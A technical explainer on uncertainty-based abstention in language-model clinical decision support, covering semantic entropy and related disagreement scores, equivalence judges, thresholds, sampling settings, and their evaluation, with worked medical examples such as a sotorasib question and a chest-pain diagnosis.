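# Uncertainty-based abstention in language model decision support

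## How disagreement among answers can trigger a refusal or handoff

Uncertainty-based abstention is a way to keep unreliable answers from a language model's users. The system asks the model the same question several times. If the answers agree in meaning, the system shows one of them. If they disagree too much, it withholds the answer (an abstention) and may also send the case to a named person or queue (a handoff).

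Much of the testing uses medical questions because the intended use is clinical decision support, which is software that gives information or recommendations for preventing, diagnosing or treating a patient's condition. A wrong answer there can do harm even when it goes through a doctor first. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in which erroneous suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points. The physicians had been trained to use AI and were free not to consult the model.

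### One question from start to finish

Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a language model what the lung cancer drug sotorasib targets. The correct answer is KRAS G12C, a mutant form of the protein KRAS. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses this question as an example of how a model given identical instructions sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. A pharmacist who got the second answer would think the drug was meant for the wrong patients.

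Before showing any answer, the system collects ten, the number that Farquhar and colleagues used for single-sentence answers. In an invented example, seven name G12C and three name G12D.

Next, an equivalence judge, which can be another language model or a fixed rule, sorts the ten answers into meaning clusters, so that answers that say the same thing are grouped together. "KRAS G12C" and "It inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS" belong in one cluster, while "KRAS G12D" belongs in another, even though it differs from the first answer by a single letter. The opposite problem, where answers are worded differently but mean the same thing, is just as common in medicine. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) gives the example of "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which belong in the same cluster.

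The system computes a disagreement score from the clusters. The simplest score is the share of answers outside the largest cluster, here 3 out of 10, or 0.3. Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, which accounts for how the answers are spread across all the clusters. The system then compares the score with a threshold that its builders set in advance. With a threshold of 0.2, the score for the sotorasib question is too high, so the system either shows the pharmacist a notice that it has no reliable answer or sends the question to a colleague in oncology. If nine of the ten answers had agreed, the score would have been 0.1 and the pharmacist would have seen an answer. That answer can come from the largest cluster, or the system can generate a new one with the randomness turned nearly off.

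Comparing the raw text without the judge would make the score nearly useless for free-text answers. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), researchers ran each query 500 times and measured the spread of the diagnoses in bits, where zero means that every run gave the same answer. The mean spread was 0.170 bits when they counted each distinct string as a separate answer, but only 0.017 bits after they mapped the strings to clinical categories, so about nine-tenths of the apparent disagreement was wording. Wording would probably account for a smaller share in ordinary use, because their set-up held the diagnostic hypothesis fixed and resampled only the text generated from it, which left little room for real disagreement.

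### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model doesn't look up a stored reply. At each step it assigns a number, the logit, to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token at random with those probabilities as weights. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the front-runner. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of token $i$ with logit $z_i$ at temperature $T$:

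$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model has written "KRAS G12" and can continue only with C, which has a logit of 2, or D, which has a logit of 1. At temperature 1, it writes C 73% of the time and D 27% of the time, roughly the seven-to-three split above. At temperature 2, the split is 62% to 38%, and at temperature 0.1, D appears about once in 20,000 draws. The logits are the same at every temperature, so a builder who sets the temperature near zero to make the product look consistent will get ten matching answers and a disagreement score of zero, even though the model has no more information than before. Farquhar and colleagues sampled the ten answers for their score at temperature 1 and used 0.1 only for the single answer whose accuracy they checked.

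Commercial services vary their output even at temperature zero, although *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that the model should in theory always pick the most likely token at that setting. According to the company Thinking Machines, as summarised by the software developer Willison (2025), servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size changes with the load, which is enough to change the output. This variation is a by-product of server traffic, so it is no substitute for deliberate sampling.

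Some current models do not let the builder set the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, tells them to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities from requests in which the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature on Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. Asking the question ten times and comparing the answers still works on such models, but the provider decides how much randomness to use in sampling, so the builder cannot simply follow a method that calls for temperature 1.

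### What scattered answers indicate

If the training text stated a fact often and consistently, training puts nearly all of the probability on different wordings of that fact, and ten sampled answers fall into one cluster. If the text had little on the subject, the probability stays spread over many answers that merely have the right form, and the model picks among them by chance. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model what the protein STARD10 does. Its answers included regulating the cell's internal skeleton, regulating a step in the formation of egg and sperm cells, and regulating fat metabolism. Each read like a sentence from a biology abstract. The researchers call such wrong answers confabulations, meaning that their content is arbitrary and depends on something irrelevant, such as the seed of the random number generator.

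High disagreement suggests an error more strongly than low disagreement suggests a correct answer. A model that has learned a misconception can repeat it in every sample (a consistent error), which keeps the disagreement score low.

Low disagreement among a model's answers also doesn't show that the question has a settled answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, put 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 models, ten times each at temperature 1, and to 25 physicians. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet in the median case, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation all ten times, and the models' variability was essentially uncorrelated with the physicians' (average correlation −0.005). These dilemmas were conflicts of values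 with no right answer, so the result doesn't count against using disagreement to detect factual errors. But a builder who hopes to route contested judgement calls to a human will need another trigger.

### Abstention, refusal and the model's own doubts

A model may also decline because a request is dangerous. In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish safety refusal, in which the model declines a harmful or disallowed request that it may be able to fulfil, from abstention, in which it lacks a sufficient basis for a reliable answer. The literature does not use these terms consistently. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as any refusal to answer, including refusals based on human values.

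Suppose a toxicologist asks about a lethal dose and the model refuses ten times out of ten. Because the refusals all mean the same thing, the disagreement score is zero, and the system displays a refusal as though it were a dependable answer. To prevent this, the software has to recognise refusals before it computes the score and count them separately.

Telling a model that it may decline does not ensure that it will do so when it should. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), annotators found 38 altered medical questions on which a clinician would have deferred, asked for more information or ordered tests. The model abstained on 5 of them. The wording of the option also matters. In *CLEAR* (2026), GPT-5.2 abstained in over half of the cases from which the researchers had removed the correct diagnosis, but in only a quarter when the option to abstain read "I don't know". A system that computes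 its own score does not rely on the model to decide when to abstain.

Three common sources of an uncertainty score are repeated sampling, token probabilities and stated confidence. Repeated sampling measures disagreement by comparing the meanings of several complete answers. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to the words of an answer, and they mix uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the phrasing. Stated confidence is what the model writes about how sure it is, which *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) calls "in-dialogue uncertainty."

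### Coverage and the error rate among answered cases

Coverage and selective risk describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Suppose a model would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The system declines 30 questions, of which the model would have gotten 14 wrong and 16 right.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
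|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 64 | 6 | 70 |
| Declined | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| All questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Coverage is 70%. Of the 70 answered cases, 6 are wrong, an error rate of 8.6%, compared with 20% without abstention. Abstaining also withholds 16 correct answers.

Neither number means much alone, since a system can reach a very low error rate by answering almost nothing. Some papers add a third figure, such as risk reduction, which *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) defines as the proportional fall in the number of wrong answers the system gives. In the example, wrong answers fall from 20 to 6, a reduction of 70%. This figure overstates the benefit of abstaining, because declining 30 questions at random would on average cut the wrong answers from 20 to 14, a reduction of 30%, without changing the error rate among answered cases.

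Coverage also depends on how much evidence is available for each case. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) let the model Qwen either decide a clinical case or abstain, and varied how much of the evidence it saw. Qwen decided 42% of the cases when it saw a quarter of the evidence and 88% when it saw all of it. The model chose when to abstain without using a disagreement score, but in systems that do use one, many declined cases may likewise need a missing test result more than a second opinion. The paper's main experiment accordingly also let models ask for more information.

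### From the reject option to Flan-PaLM

Letting a machine decline to answer when it is uncertain is an older idea than language models. In the 1950s, engineers working on machines that read printed characters let them reject characters they could not classify well. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule for doing this, which weighs the harm of an error against the harm of a rejection. Pattern recognition researchers have called this the reject option ever since.

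In *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues at Google (2023) ran an early medical test with a large language model, the 540-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM. They used MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They sampled 41 answers to each question, each with its own written reasoning, and withheld the chosen option when too few samples matched it. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose as they withheld more, reaching 82.5% with 45% of the questions deferred. The model's headline accuracy on the whole set was 67.6%.

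Out of 100 questions, the system answers 55 and gets about 45 right and 10 wrong. If the headline accuracy also held for the run with 41 samples, about 22 of the 45 withheld answers would have been right. The agreement count therefore clearly helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but filtering by it also withheld many correct answers. Singhal and colleagues called the analysis preliminary.

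In later work on the same benchmark, Wang and colleagues drew eight samples per question from a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. All eight answers agreed on 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. A stricter threshold on the vote would not have caught these errors, because the answers already agreed completely.

### Three assumptions

A disagreement threshold can catch only the errors that change from sample to sample. The share of errors that do so differs between models and between kinds of question, so a good result on exam questions doesn't show that the threshold will work on a hospital's own questions.

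Measuring disagreement also requires judging whether two answers mean the same thing. The Flan-PaLM test avoided this problem because multiple-choice answers match when their letters match. Free-text clinical answers can differ only in a dose, a negation or one letter of a mutation's name. Measured disagreement will be too low if the judge treats such answers as equivalent, and too high if it treats paraphrases as different.

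Finally, a handoff improves accuracy only if the person who receives the declined cases does better on them than the model would have. In the example of 100 questions, the model was right on 16 of the 30 that the system declined, so a clinician who takes over those 30 must get more than 16 right for the handoff to raise the total number of correct answers. This can be difficult, because some questions that are hard for the model will also be hard for people, and the clinician may be seeing them late in a shift with no more information than the model had. Singhal and colleagues did not test how clinicians perform on the declined questions. Their 82.5% is the accuracy on the questions that the system did not decline.

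## Computing a disagreement score from repeated answers

Suppose an emergency physician asks a system for the most likely diagnosis of a patient with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and the system samples ten answers. Six are pulmonary embolism (a clot blocking an artery in the lung), three are pneumonia, and one is pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart). The disagreement score for these answers can range from 0.39 to 3 depending on the formula, so a threshold can't be interpreted without knowing which formula was used.

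### Sorting the answers into clusters

Farquhar and colleagues cluster answers by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other. The procedure takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer that matches none of them starts a new cluster. The entailment check includes the question with each answer, because a bare phrase like "pulmonary embolism" asserts nothing on its own and so can't entail anything.

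This takes 9 comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ. The chest pain example takes 12 if the six embolism answers come first and the pericarditis answer last. Each comparison runs in both directions. The calculations below assume the judge gets these comparisons right.

### Scores that count answers

Write $p_k$ for the share of answers in cluster $k$, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The share outside the largest cluster, the score used for the sotorasib question, is

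$$1 - \max_k p_k = 1 - 0.6 = 0.4$$

This score is easy to explain to a clinician, and on multiple-choice questions it needs no equivalence judge. But it ignores how answers other than the most common one are distributed. Six answers of embolism and four of pneumonia would also score 0.4, as would six of embolism and four different diagnoses with one vote each.

Discrete semantic entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

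$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 = 0.90$$

The score is 0 when all ten answers agree and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ when they all differ. A six-to-four split between two answers scores 0.67. When six answers are embolism and the other four all differ from one another, the score is 1.23.

The formula works with any base of logarithm, and studies use different ones. The ten answers score 0.90 with natural logarithms, 1.30 with base 2 and 0.39 with base 10. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) uses base 2, so five answers can score up to 2.32, compared with 1.61 with natural logarithms. If a builder copies a threshold of 1 from a study that uses base 2, the system would decline the chest pain question with base 2 but answer it with natural logarithms. With base 10 it would never decline a question, because ten answers can score at most 1.

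*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts every score between 0 and 1 and makes it independent of the logarithm's base. With ten samples, the score equals the base-10 entropy, 0.39.

### Weighting answers by their probability

Farquhar and colleagues' main version of semantic entropy replaces the counts with the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers. The probability of an answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks as the answer gets longer. To stop long answers from dominating the result, the method averages the log-probabilities over the $N$ tokens:

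$$\tilde P(s \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)\right)$$

It then adds up these values within each cluster, divides each sum by the total over all clusters, and puts the resulting shares into the entropy formula. Suppose the value is 0.8 for each embolism answer, 0.5 for each pneumonia answer and 0.3 for the pericarditis answer. The sums are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which give shares of 0.727, 0.227 and 0.045. The entropy is 0.71, down from 0.90, because the model assigned less probability to the dissenting answers.

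This version needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. *SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating entropy from small samples, classes this version as dependent on those probabilities and the discrete version as usable with the answers alone. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed about equally well, and say that averaging over length has little theoretical justification, although it has worked in practice. The weighted version is therefore mainly of interest when an open-weight model is sampled only a few times, because counting then produces many tied scores and the probabilities can break the ties.

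### Scores from graded similarity

Suppose two of the six embolism answers are "pulmonary embolism with infarction", meaning that some lung tissue has died. This entails "pulmonary embolism", but not the reverse. A strict judge would split the six answers into groups of four and two, raising the entropy from 0.90 to 1.28, while a lenient judge would keep them together and leave it at 0.90.

Graded methods record partial agreement between answers instead of classing each pair as the same or different. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes the common ones. A small language model trained to recognise entailment estimates the probability that answer $i$ entails answer $j$ and the probability of the reverse. The average of these probabilities is the similarity of the two answers, $S_{ij}$. For "embolism"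 and "embolism with infarction", it is about 0.5. The similarities form a graph in which each answer is a point and the link between answers $i$ and $j$ has strength $S_{ij}$.

The score called Deg is one minus the average similarity over all pairs of the $M$ answers, including each answer paired with itself:

$$U_{\text{Deg}} = 1 - \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}$$

With three clean clusters, 46 of the 100 pairs match and the score is 0.54. If the two infarction answers are instead given a similarity of 0.5, the score rises to 0.62, midway between the 0.54 from a lenient judge and the 0.70 from a strict one.

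EigV works as a count of meanings that can take fractional values. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes the graph. It is exactly 3 for three clean clusters and 3.3 in the infarction case. Because it largely ignores cluster sizes, it would also be 3 if the answers split into clean clusters of four, three and three.

Kernel language entropy turns the similarities into a matrix $K$, scaled so its diagonal sums to 1, and applies the entropy formula to the eigenvalues of $K$ instead of the cluster shares. With clean clusters, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the score is again 0.90. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that the two entropies are equal when links exist only within clusters. In the infarction case, using the similarities directly as the kernel gives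 a score of 1.21. The published method first smooths the graph, which adds a setting for the builder to choose.

Graded scores also avoid a weakness of one-at-a-time clustering, where the result can depend on the order of the answers. Li and Du (2026) point out this weakness in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. If A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C, starting with B produces one cluster and starting with A produces two. Li and Du let each answer belong partly to several groups and use a variant of entropy with an adjustable weight for rare meanings. Their method adds several settings, and anyone building a clinical system would have to choose and justify each one.

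Another way to measure similarity is to represent each answer as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compute how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. This is a poor choice for clinical answers. Wang and Zhang found that entailment-based scores generally did better, and they suggest that two answers can have similar embeddings even when they conflict on a name, a date or a quantity.

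| Score | Value for the ten answers | Needed from the model | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share outside the largest cluster | 0.40 | Answers only | Multiple choice, or a score that users must understand |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.90 | Answers only | Short free-text answers from any model |
| Probability-weighted semantic entropy | 0.71 with the invented probabilities | Answers and token probabilities | Open-weight models with few samples |
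| Deg | 0.54 | Answers only | Answers that partly overlap |
| EigV | 3 | Answers only | Overlapping answers, when the number of rival meanings matters |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.90 | Answers only | Overlapping answers, on the same scale as entropy |

### The test by Farquhar and colleagues

Kuhn and colleagues described semantic entropy in 2023. Farquhar and colleagues added the discrete version and tested the method on a larger scale in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which later studies usually compare against.

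The researchers used six open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school arithmetic. They withheld the source passages that accompany some sets, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. GPT-4 marked each model's low-temperature answer as right or wrong against a reference answer.

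The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy reached 0.790. Entropy computed from token probabilities without clustering reached 0.691, so grouping answers by meaning helped considerably. Asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true reached 0.698, and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations to predict correctness reached 0.687. The classifier did worse when it was trained and tested on different question sets.

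The 0.790 average covers wrong answers of every kind, including consistent errors, which no disagreement score can detect. It stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. But the models are now several generations old, and the life-science questions were about facts from the research literature. Answering them is a different task from assessing a patient.

### How semantic entropy compares now

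Wang and Zhang tested 24 methods that need only a model's visible output. They used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each of three free-text sets and five samples at temperature 1. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.761, tenth among the eleven methods that compare sampled answers. Deg and kernel language entropy both averaged about 0.78, only two points higher.

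The larger gain came from asking the model to state its confidence each time it answered. In verbalized probability distribution (VPD), the model lists several candidate answers, including "none of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. For the chest pain patient, one reply might give embolism 0.6, pneumonia 0.25, pericarditis 0.05 and none of these 0.1. Repeating the request five times and averaging the probabilities within meaning clusters raised the AUROC to 0.825. A single VPD reply averaged 0.771, slightly better than semantic entropy from five samples. With GPT-5-mini, the single reply scored 0.82 and semantic entropy scored 0.72.

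Semantic entropy fell further behind on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.692. The best method on those questions scored 0.858 and had the model write an argument for each option before assigning probabilities.

In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked Deg and EigV first overall among 16 methods for direct answers without written reasoning. The overall ranking is little guide to how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. On trivia questions with Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest Qwen model in the test, Deg, EigV and semantic entropy all had an AUROC of 0.699. Deg and EigV did better on calibration, which is how closely a score matches the observed frequency of being right. But a disagreement score isn't a probability, and a builder can rescale it on local data without changing how it ranks the cases.

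The same study found an AUROC of 0.459 for semantic entropy on school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, slightly worse than chance. The model had to answer without showing any working and got nearly everything wrong, so the figure depends on a handful of right answers. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) also found that semantic entropy was higher for right answers than for wrong ones in models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. That test used only 50 questions per subject, but both results justify checking that wrong answers get higher scores before using the score with a very small model.

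Results also vary between models of similar size. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy on one trivia set ranging from 0.752 with Gemma 3 4B to 0.884 with Llama 3.2 3B.

Semantic entropy is a reasonable baseline, though newer methods often beat it. The counting and graded scores all use the same sampled answers, so a builder can store the answers once and compare the scores on local cases with little extra work. VPD needs a different prompt, but it did well enough to be worth including in the comparison.

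### How many samples, and at what temperature

Suppose the model gives an answer other than its most common one 20% of the time. With five samples, the chance that all of them agree is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With ten samples it is 11%, and with fifteen it is 3.5%. When all the samples agree, every score above is at its minimum, so with five samples the scores would show no disagreement on about a third of such questions.

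Small samples also limit the choice of threshold. Five answers can form only seven combinations of cluster sizes, so discrete semantic entropy has seven possible values. Ten answers can form 42 combinations.

Entropy computed from counts is also too low on average, because rare answers often don't appear in the sample. *Partitioning the Sample Space for a More Precise Shannon Entropy Estimation* (2025) shows this in a simulation where only 141 of 1,000 possible outcomes appeared in the sample. The missing outcomes had a combined probability of less than 5%, yet they caused most of the underestimate. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found the same bias in discrete semantic entropy at typical sample sizes, compared with a 100-sample reference.

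In the chest pain example, suppose that 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are the model's true probabilities. The true entropy is 0.90, but the average score would be 0.67 with five samples and 0.78 with ten. Dividing by the logarithm of the sample count changes these averages to 0.42 and 0.34, so the smaller sample now has the higher score. A builder who changes the number of samples therefore has to set the threshold again, even with normalised scores.

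*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* applies a statistical correction for the meanings that the sample probably missed, although the correction can overshoot when a very rare meaning turns up early. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a small training set to estimate how many different meanings the answers to a question tend to have, and updates that estimate for each new question as answers come in. Even with either correction, five matching answers don't show whether the model always gives that answer or gives it 80% of the time.

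Farquhar and colleagues chose ten samples after comparing different numbers, and Wang and Zhang found that the AUROC of sampling methods generally rose with more samples. Ten is a sensible starting point. Fifteen may be worth the extra computation if a patient could be harmed by missing an alternative answer that the model gives about one time in five.

Temperature changes the score too. If the diagnosis depended on a single token with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, the true entropy would be 0.59 at temperature 0.5, 0.90 at temperature 1 and 1.04 at temperature 2. Temperature 1 is the natural choice because it samples from the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures make the less likely answers appear less often, and very high ones add answers that the model would otherwise rarely give.

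Other sampling settings can remove alternatives completely. Farquhar and colleagues drew each token from the 50 most likely ones, and only from the smallest group that together held 90% of the probability. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details, but in the single-token example embolism and pneumonia already make up the 90%, so the second limit would exclude pericarditis. A model that doesn't accept a temperature setting may not accept these limits either. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects temperature and both limits. Users of that model should therefore record when the provider's defaults change.

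### Cost, delay and cheaper substitutes

Sampling ten answers and generating one more at low temperature to display takes eleven model calls. Displaying an answer from the largest cluster instead reduces this to ten. Clustering adds between 9 and 45 pairwise comparisons, or 18 to 90 checks if each comparison runs in both directions. Graded methods always need all 45 comparisons.

Sampling ten answers need not take ten times as long, because the system can request them all at once. The user then waits for the slowest answer and the clustering. The software library *probly* (2026) includes a semantic entropy pipeline that processes answers and entailment checks in batches, since these two stages take most of the computation. Token use is harder to reduce. Mudgal's system used about 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer, although the total includes passing uncertain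 questions to a larger model. Models that reason before answering repeat the reasoning for every sample, and the reasoning usually uses most of the tokens.

A semantic entropy probe avoids sampling in daily use. Phillips and colleagues describe how it works. The builder first samples and clusters answers to a set of training questions and labels each question as high or low in entropy. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label from the model's internal activations as it processes the question. In use, the probe needs one pass through the model and can flag a question before the model has written anything. (Training a probe on right and wrong answers instead can help with errors that repeat in every sample.)

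Probes require access to activations, so they can't be used with models available only through a commercial service. They also depend on the training questions resembling the ones in use. Farquhar and colleagues' trained classifier lost accuracy on unfamiliar question sets, and an entropy probe could well do the same when a hospital adds a new specialty. For a closed model, the substitute that needs the least computation is a single VPD reply. However, stated confidence can reflect a habit of expression learned in training, so this method needs checking on local cases too.

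### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A consultation note for the chest pain patient might name a diagnosis, recommend a scan and propose a drug. Ten such notes will almost never entail one another in full, so whole-answer clustering would put each in its own cluster and give every note the maximum score. Regenerating the note sentence by sentence doesn't help either, because one version of the second sentence may discuss the scan and another the drug, and the score would count differences in topic order as disagreement.

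Farquhar and colleagues instead check each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the text into individual factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim would answer. For "heparin should start before the scan", one might be "What treatment should begin before imaging?"
3. The original model answers each question three times, as briefly as possible.
4. The system computes semantic entropy over the three answers plus the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

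The researchers tested the score on 21 short biographies by GPT-4, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The score separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. It also did better than a method that showed GPT-4 the alternative answers first, although that method was slightly better once the system had rejected the 20% of claims with the highest scores. Most errors came from the question-writing step, because some questions missed the point of the claim. GPT-4 also often declined to answer, so when more than half of the answers contained words such as "unknown" or "not provided", the researchers set the uncertainty to its maximum.

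The procedure is expensive. A biography had about seven claims, which means 126 short answers, plus the calls to split the text and write the questions. Wang and Zhang describe cheaper methods that regenerate the whole text a fixed number of times and compare each sentence or claim with the new versions. SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence $o$ by the average probability that a new version $y_i$ contradicts it:

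$$U(o) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} P(\text{contradiction} \mid y_i, o)$$

A related method, LUQ-ATOMIC, splits the text into individual facts and measures how well the other versions support each one. With ten versions, these methods need ten long generations, however many claims the text contains.

Averaging the claim scores can hide an unstable claim. If nine claims score 0 and the drug dose scores 0.90, the note averages 0.09 and looks safe. Using the highest claim score, or marking the unstable claim in the text, avoids this problem. None of these methods detects omissions, such as an allergy the note should have mentioned.

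### Rewording the question or asking other models

Changing the input can also produce disagreement. In SPUQ (sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification), the model answers a question and several rewordings of it. The score measures how closely the answers to the rewordings match the original answer, giving more weight to rewordings that are closer in meaning to the original question. This tests whether the answer depends on phrasing, which repeated sampling of one prompt cannot show.

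In Wang and Zhang's comparison, with four rewordings per question, SPUQ averaged an AUROC of 0.776, about the same as Deg. With GPT-5-mini, SPUQ scored 0.77, against 0.75 for Deg and 0.72 for semantic entropy. Rewording may therefore be useful with commercial models, especially where the builder can't control the temperature. In medicine, however, a rewording can change the case. If it turns "no history of clots" into "history of clots", the answers should differ, and that difference will wrongly raise the measured uncertainty. Rewording only the instruction, and not the patient's details, avoids the problem. For questions about images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* describes a similar approach that gradually alters both the image and the text, then clusters the answers.

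A disagreement score can also be computed from the answers of different models. Suppose one model answers "pulmonary embolism" all five times and another answers "pneumonia" all five times. Each model's answers have an entropy of zero, but the ten pooled answers have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which comparing a model's answer with a second model's added useful information even when the second model was weaker. Models trained on similar text can still make the same error, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts.

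The models should answer separately. In Collab, several copies of a model with different roles discuss a question before settling on an answer. Wang and Zhang suspect that majority answers sometimes swayed the minority and reinforced a wrong consensus. If the copy that proposed pericarditis switches to the majority answer during the discussion, the final answers no longer contain the disagreement that the score is meant to measure.

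## Judging whether two answers mean the same thing

The scores for the chest pain patient were based on the equivalence judge sorting the ten answers correctly, into six of pulmonary embolism, three of pneumonia and one of pericarditis. Discrete semantic entropy was then 0.90. If the judge puts three of the embolism answers in a separate cluster because they say "a clot in the lung", this false split raises the entropy to 1.31. If the judge instead puts the pneumonia answers in with the embolism answers, this false merge lowers the entropy from 0.90 to 0.33.

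| Grouping | Cluster sizes | Entropy | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | Declines | Answers |
| Embolism split in two | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1.31 | Declines | Declines |
| Pneumonia merged with embolism | 9, 1 | 0.33 | Answers | Answers |

The false split makes the system decline a question it should have answered if the threshold is 1.0, and the false merge makes it answer one it should have declined if the threshold is 0.6. The false merge is usually worse, because the physician sees an answer with no sign that the model's answers differed in meaning. But besides reducing coverage, a false split can change which answer the system displays. Here it leaves three clusters tied for largest, so a system that displays an answer from the largest cluster might show pneumonia.

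### Three ways to compare a pair

The entailment judge that uses the least compute is a small classifier. Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of the language model DeBERTa with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on pairs of sentences with known relations. It reads the two answers, each with the question attached, and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The system then swaps the answers and runs the classifier again. It counts the answers as equivalent only if the result is entailment both times.

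Some systems also require a minimum probability of entailment. The triage system in *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* groups two diagnoses only if this probability is at least 0.7 in each direction.

A general-purpose language model can do the same job from a prompt. For single-sentence answers, Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters. They gave it the question and two possible answers, and asked whether the first entails the second. A builder can also send all the answers at once. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, gives the judging model a question with all its sampled answers and asks it to group those with the same clinical meaning. This takes one call instead of up to 90, and the prompt can define what counts as the same meaning.

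One method treats two answers as equivalent if the similarity between their embeddings exceeds a cut-off. It is fast because the embedding model runs only once per answer. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) worked in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, and used a cut-off of 0.75 that native speakers helped to choose.

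*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compares all three methods with groups made by a human annotator. The questions were short general ones with several right answers, such as naming a continent. On questions where the sampled answers had more than one meaning, the small classifier agreed with the annotator on 85% of pairs, the language model on 84%, and embeddings on at most 82%, which fell to 66% with a looser cut-off. Answers to these questions are much easier to group than answers to clinical ones.

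### When matches don't form groups

When answers are clustered one at a time, the clusters can depend on the order of the answers if A matches B and B matches C, but A doesn't match C. True two-way entailment never produces this conflict, but a judge that makes mistakes can. A similarity cut-off can produce it even without mistakes, since A and C may each be close enough to B but too far from each other.

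Looser entailment rules have the same problem. When Farquhar and colleagues used the small classifier to check claims in long texts, it missed some equivalent answers, so they counted two answers as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. Under this rule, "stroke" matches both "ischaemic stroke" (a clot blocks an artery) and "haemorrhagic stroke" (a blood vessel bleeds), even though those two answers contradict each other.

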